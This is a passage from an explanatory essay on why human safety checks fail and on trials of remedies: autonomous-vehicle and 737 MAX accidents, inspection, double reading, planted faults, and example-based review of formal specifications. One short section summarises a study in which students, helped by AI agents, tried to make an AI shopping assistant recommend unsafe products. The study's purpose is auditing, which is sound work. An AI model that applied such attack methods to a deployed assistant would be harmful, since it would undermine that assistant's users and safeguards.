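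Another check failed the next day, when Cruise's representatives met regulators and did not point out the dragging, which more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about. The representatives played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, but it interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included GM and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both investigations present Cruise as favourably as possible. Their findings against the company are therefore more persuasive than their findings in its favour.

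### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness, though it used no machine learning. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS activated when it should not have on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

Boeing had assumed in its safety assessments that pilots would respond to such a fault with "immediate and appropriate" corrective action, as Shepardson (2019) reported for Reuters. Participants in the SMIRK workshop made a similar assumption about drivers.

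The pilots on the two flights faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) recommended testing how pilots react to all the alerts a fault may cause. Aerospace America reports that Boeing had not done this during the original testing.

The assumption passed review partly because the rules allowed it. The NTSB found that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, allowed such assumptions without clearly explaining how to account for multiple alerts. An assessor could therefore follow the guidance and still approve an assumption that nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

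The planned redesign would make the aircraft less dependent on the pilots. Shepardson reports that MCAS would no longer operate if its two sensors' readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would not activate repeatedly while the problem remained.

The NTSB said it was examining the certification assumptions, not the pilots' actions, but in Tempe it named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The two documents had different purposes, and the operator's conduct was much harder to defend. Still, both designs depended on people responding promptly, and they didn't. Investigators can describe this as human error or as a false assumption, and readers who see only the first description may replace the person without changing the design.

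### The school in Minab

A 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Its causes are still unsettled. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes an AI-enabled targeting system that the US military used in the war, denies that its software was to blame.

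The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. The case is not good evidence about either the software or the human checks until official findings establish how old the information about the building was, who had to confirm it, and whether that person had the time and authority to stop the strike.

### What accident reports can and cannot show

A detailed accident report can show how separate decisions combine. In Tempe, holding back the brakes was easier to defend if an attentive operator was ready to act. Having only one operator was easier to defend if supervisors monitored that person, but they rarely did. A review of any one of these decisions alone could have missed the danger, which depended on the others. The NTSB also traced several of the failures to the same safety culture, so they were not independent.

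An accident can also disprove a general claim, as a counterexample does in formal verification. Two crashes showed that pilots do not always respond as Boeing had assumed.

Accident reports cannot show how often a check succeeds, because there is no accident to investigate when an operator brakes in time. If operators at one company catch 99 of every 100 dangerous failures and operators at another catch 50, the reports on one fatal crash at each company could still look much the same.

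Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of its operators breaking its rule against using phones. But it kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate how common phone use was.

Records of near misses give some context for the San Francisco accident. NHTSA analysed 1,113 reports, identified by Cruise, of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians. Five of these conflicts ended in a collision. But the figures don't show how often a human check prevented harm, and some of the conflicts may have been easy to resolve.

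### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended. Those he told rated that outcome as more likely than the other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

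Readers of an accident report know which of the system's many weaknesses mattered, so when judging whether a team should have found a missing requirement, it helps to ask what the team knew beforehand. The criticism of Uber is well supported, because before the crash the company was training its operators for the situation its software did not allow for, and it had caught operators using phones.

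The Cruise case is less clear. Staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the taxi to have tracked the woman through the first collision, and few people would have predicted that exact sequence of events. Koopman replies that developers' opinions about what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The more general requirement to stay still after hitting what may be a person is easier to defend, because any team designing a car's response to collisions has to consider that someone may be underneath.

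Hindsight can also make a remedy look better than it is. Uber's engineers knew how the woman had moved when they simulated the crash with their new software, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians who move unusually. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the one-second wait, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

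## Trials and proposals for making human checks more reliable

Investigators can often identify which check failed before an accident, but not what would have made it work. Testing a remedy takes a trial in which some people use it and others don't. A few remedies have had such trials with working professionals, others have had one small experiment, and some are only proposals. None of the trials below tested people reviewing specifications or safety cases for safety-critical AI, so even the strongest evidence comes from related kinds of work.

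### Structured inspection

In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM published a procedure for finding defects in software by reading it. Inspectors read the document separately, meet to pool their findings and discard false alarms, and send the list to the author for correction. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) cites claims that inspections find between 50 and 90 percent of defects. It also cites evidence that the meetings find few new defects, so the result depends mainly on how each inspector reads.

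Many companies give inspectors a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The questions usually come from past defects, so inspectors may overlook new kinds of defect. The checklist often has too many questions and little guidance on how to answer them, and every inspector has to check everything.

In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes the role of a particular stakeholder and uses the document to produce something that stakeholder would produce. An inspector acting as a tester, for instance, writes test cases. To write a test case for the rule that a car must brake within one second, the inspector has to decide when the second starts. An inspector with a checklist might only confirm that the rule has a time limit.

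Laitenberger and colleagues compared perspective-based reading with checklists in three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Pairs who used perspective-based reading found more defects in code, with less effort per defect. The studies were quasi-experiments, without full random assignment, so other differences may explain part of the gain. *Using Inspection Technology* (2000) reports a similar result for design documents: teams found 58 percent of defects with perspective-based reading and 43 percent with checklists. But in an experiment with 59 students, both methods found about 70 percent. Perspective-based reading is therefore a sensible choice, but it does not reliably find more defects than checklists.

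Adding inspectors helps only up to a point. In an experiment that Laitenberger and colleagues describe, two inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four found little more than two. Shared blind spots could explain this. Laitenberger and colleagues also note that requirements inspections often involve more people, because there is no earlier specification to compare the requirements with.

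### A second independent reader

In England's breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. In 2018, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published an analysis of a year's records for 805,206 women at 33 centres. The first readers wanted to recall 4.8 percent of the women for further tests. Recalling every woman either reader picked would have raised this to 6.2 percent, but arbitration brought it down to 4.1 percent. Of the 7,055 cancers detected, 627, or 9 percent, were noticed only by the second reader.

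The second reader therefore increased detection, and arbitration prevented a rise in false alarms. A team reviewing specifications could do the same by investigating each disagreement instead of rejecting every specification that one reviewer dislikes. The records do not include the number of cancers that both readers missed. The cancers that only the second reader noticed tended to be smaller.

The same research group also tested a way to make the readers' mistakes less alike. Two people who read a batch of mammograms in the same order might both be tired when they reach the same images. In a randomised trial with nearly 1.2 million women, some second readers worked through the batch in reverse. Readers found cancer in about 0.9 percent of women either way, so reversing the order did not improve detection.

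### What the standards say about independence

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. It requires "independence" for some objectives, meaning that someone other than the item's developer must check the item, or a tool must do the equivalent.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
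|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 26 | 2 |

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in cars, defines degrees of independence for reviewers. At the lowest mandatory degree, the reviewer only has to be a different person from the author. At the next, the reviewer must come from another team and report to a different manager. At the highest, the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The 2018 edition requires this degree for reviews of the hazard analysis at every risk level, but for reviews of the safety case only at the highest risk level.

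These rules stop people from approving their own work and protect reviewers from a manager who wants to meet a deadline. But the earlier calculation of repeated approvals assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent, and the rules do not ensure this. Neither standard requires a company to measure the share of faults its reviewers catch.

### Planted faults

Software in airport X-ray machines occasionally inserts a fictitious weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag, and afterwards notifies the screener that it was not real. The airport can then calculate each screener's detection rate, and screeners get more practice at finding threats than they would from real ones alone.

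In 2016, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez published an analysis of four months of records of screeners' responses to fictitious threats. They found that detection got worse during busy shifts, and that the decline began within the first ten minutes. Real threats are too rare to reveal such a pattern. But because every screener in the study saw fictitious threats, it does not show whether seeing them kept screeners more alert.

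Laboratory evidence suggests that short bursts of practice could help reviewers catch rare problems. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2007, they interrupted a long search with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback. People then missed fewer of the rare targets, mainly because they became more willing to report one, which also produces more false alarms.

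Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain, an idea that Harlan Mills of IBM applied to software in the 1970s. Suppose a team plants 20 faults in a specification, and reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 real faults. They have found 60 percent of the planted faults. If they have also found 60 percent of the real ones:

real faults = 9 × 20 / 12 = 15

About 6 real faults then remain. Unlike the capture-recapture method that SMIRK's team used, this works with a single reviewer.

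The calculation assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. If reviewers caught only 30 percent of the real faults, there were 30 and 21 remain. The estimate is also subject to chance. Finding 12 of 20 planted faults is compatible with a true detection rate from about 39 to 78 percent, which would put the number of real faults between about 12 and 23.

A team can easily plant a wrong threshold or delete the word "always", and it can remove a known requirement to see whether anyone notices. But it cannot plant an omission that nobody has thought of, such as people lying on the road before someone mentioned them. An estimate based on planted faults is therefore most informative about the kinds of fault the team already understands. The team also needs a reliable list of the planted faults so that it can correct them all before anyone uses the specification.

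### Judging examples instead of formulas

Several tools let reviewers judge particular cases instead of reading formulas or code. Suppose a language model generates two versions of the braking requirement, one of which lacks the "always". The tool searches for a drive that only one version allows, such as one that starts on an empty road and ends with the car hitting a pedestrian without braking. An engineer who rejects this drive rules out the faulty version.

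*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that narrows down candidate programs by asking the user about tests. A language model writes several programs and some tests, and the tool runs every test on every program. It first shows the user a test that splits the programs as evenly as possible into those that pass and those that fail, so that either answer removes many of them. For a program that should recognise two lower-case words joined by an underscore, it might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should count.

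In the trial, 15 programmers each did three tasks, using a different version of the tool for each. Every task started with five candidate programs, one of which was correct.

| What the programmers did first | Correct final judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and compared all five programs | 40% |
| Said whether a proposed test result was right | 84% |
| Supplied the test result themselves | 64% |

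Only the difference between 40 and 84 percent was statistically significant. Removing one or two faulty programs raises the chance of a lucky guess only from one in five to at most one in three. The tests probably also helped people see what the program should do.

In one question, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0, and the test list was 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. A user's wrong answer removes the right program, so users need a way to skip a question.

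Prasad and colleagues reduce this risk in PICK, a tool that normally removes a candidate only after two answers count against it. They tested it on regular expressions and on rules about who may access what, with 50 people in each group.

| Problem | Right after reading the candidates | Right after judging examples, candidates visible | Right after judging examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
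| Pattern of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounts | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Examples never lowered accuracy, but for variable names and access to servers the improvement could be due to chance. Some of the success with dates may have come from mistakes that happened to produce the right outcome. None of the date candidates was right, so people succeeded by eliminating them all. In the access problems, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate every candidate, even though one was right. For safety, though, ending up without a specification is usually better than approving a wrong one.

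PICK also let 50 people with no assumed knowledge of temporal logic choose formulas by judging sequences of coloured lights. They were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 43 and 44 percent for trained people in two earlier studies. Most of the advantage came from one of the three problems. The trained people also had the harder task of writing the formulas, while PICK's users chose from a set that included the right one.

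Real requirements can have hundreds of candidate formulas. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, tested a tool called ARTEMIS on requirements for a medical ventilator, an autopilot, robots in the nuclear industry and other systems. Each question ARTEMIS asks removes about half the remaining candidates, so a thousand candidates take about ten questions. ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 questions, while an earlier tool needed up to 93.

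The "user" in this test was a program that applied an expert's formula without error. A person who judged each example correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, would answer all 11 questions correctly only 57 percent of the time. Asking fewer questions reduces the person's work but makes each wrong answer more damaging.

For 14 percent of the requirements, the language model produced no acceptable formula in up to 1,000 attempts. In those cases the engineer cannot select an acceptable formula by judging examples, though doing so may reveal that none of the candidates fits. If every candidate covers only upright pedestrians, the tool may never show the engineer an example of someone lying on the road.

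*NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses language models instead of people to judge the examples. This is cheaper and may improve translation, because judging one example is easier than writing a whole formula. But the models compare the examples with the written requirement, so they are unlikely to detect when the requirement itself is not what the experts need.

This is the most promising way to improve the review of formulas. It has a better record than asking people to construct their own examples, which produced no clear benefit in the capture-the-flag experiment, but it still needs a trial with domain experts and real safety requirements.

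### Tutors for reading temporal logic

A reviewer who still has to read formulas could learn to avoid common mistakes. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) began a catalogue of such mistakes. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor based on that catalogue.

The tutor creates wrong options by changing a correct formula to match a known misreading. For "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later", the correct formula is G (e → F h). One wrong option is e → F h, which leaves out the G ("always"). A learner who chooses it sees a sequence of events that shows how the two formulas differ. The tutor then asks more questions about the misreadings behind the learner's recent mistakes, and after five wrong answers it explains the most likely misreading.

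By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23 percent of them incorrectly. A missing or imagined "always" accounted for 29 percent of the mistakes. People also commonly misread "until". Prasad, Greenman and colleagues explain in *Eventually, Understanding* that people may think "the motor is on until the robot arrives" requires the motor to stop on arrival, but the formula allows it to keep running.

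The developers have also analysed whether users answer more accurately after more questions, allowing for differences between learners and in the difficulty of the formulas. Improvement would show that people get better at the tutor's questions, but testing whether they catch more faulty specifications at work would require comparing reviewers who had used the tutor with reviewers who had not.

### AI critics

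An AI critic is a model that points out likely errors in another model's output. In 2022, OpenAI researchers found that people noticed about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In 2024, the company trained a critic for computer code, partly on programs in which people had planted bugs. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

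In that arrangement, the person mainly removed false alarms, which is useful but offers little protection against faults the critic misses. The breast-screening readers looked less closely at cancers that AI had not marked, which suggests that people could also check less thoroughly when a critic flags nothing. Both critics are old by AI standards, and newer ones probably find more faults. A good trial would therefore separately count the faults that people catch and the critic misses.

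### Auditing shared between people and AI

Park, Barreto and colleagues published such a count of who contributed what in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (September 2026), though for a different task. They asked 71 students to make an AI shopping assistant fail, for example by recommending something unsafe. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help. One AI agent suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted the report.

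With AI suggestions, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent of attempts, and they tried more kinds of attack (3.3 on average instead of 2.5). Even the messages they wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted session (13 percent, compared with 4 percent), so they may have learned from the suggestions. However, the 71 students had collectively tried every kind of attack without AI, so the suggestions broadened only individual searches. Several people with different backgrounds might cover the same range without AI.

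The agents had a different effect on judgement. The second agent flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students named the same type of failure in 96 percent of those. Only 51 of the 310 attempts counted as successful. Flagged failures and successful attempts are not the same measure, but the gap between 275 and 51 suggests that the agent flagged too many failures and the students went along with it. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

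This supports having AI suggest where to look and having people record their own verdict before they see the AI's. The second part is less certain because the results for cognitive forcing are mixed. Park and colleagues did not test the agents separately, and the students had little auditing experience and nothing at stake.

### Proposals without a trial

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, due to end in late 2027, aims to develop interfaces that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann expects that, if this succeeds, a small team could steer and audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. PICK and ARTEMIS already do part of the work of showing reviewers edge cases. Hidden assumptions are harder to show because nobody has stated them for a tool to check. ARIA also proposes monitoring, while the system runs, whether the world still fits the environment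 model, which could expose some assumptions that reviewers missed.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) proposes redesigning the overseer's job. The researchers asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases.

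Faas and colleagues derived 12 design considerations from these workshops and from research on what makes work satisfying. They recommend that overseers have clear responsibilities, varied and meaningful work, some control over how they do it, and contact with colleagues. These are reasonable goals for anyone who has to stay alert for hours, but the workshops did not measure whether such changes help people catch more errors. Concentrating on known weaknesses could also make unexpected errors easier to miss.

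Review teams could also publish their detection rates. A safety case would then state how many of the planted faults of each kind the reviewers had found, and a regulator could use that figure instead of a guess in the Bayes' rule calculation. UK breast screening provides a precedent, since its readers regularly take PERFORMS, a test that uses difficult mammograms with known correct answers.

The main danger is that a company would plant easy faults to get a good score, so an outside body should choose the faults and keep them secret until the review is over. The number of faults would also have to be large. If reviewers found 60 of 100 planted faults, their true rate on such faults would probably lie between 50 and 69 percent, a much narrower range than 20 faults could give. Few specifications could hold 100 planted faults and remain readable, so a team would need to combine results from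 many reviews.
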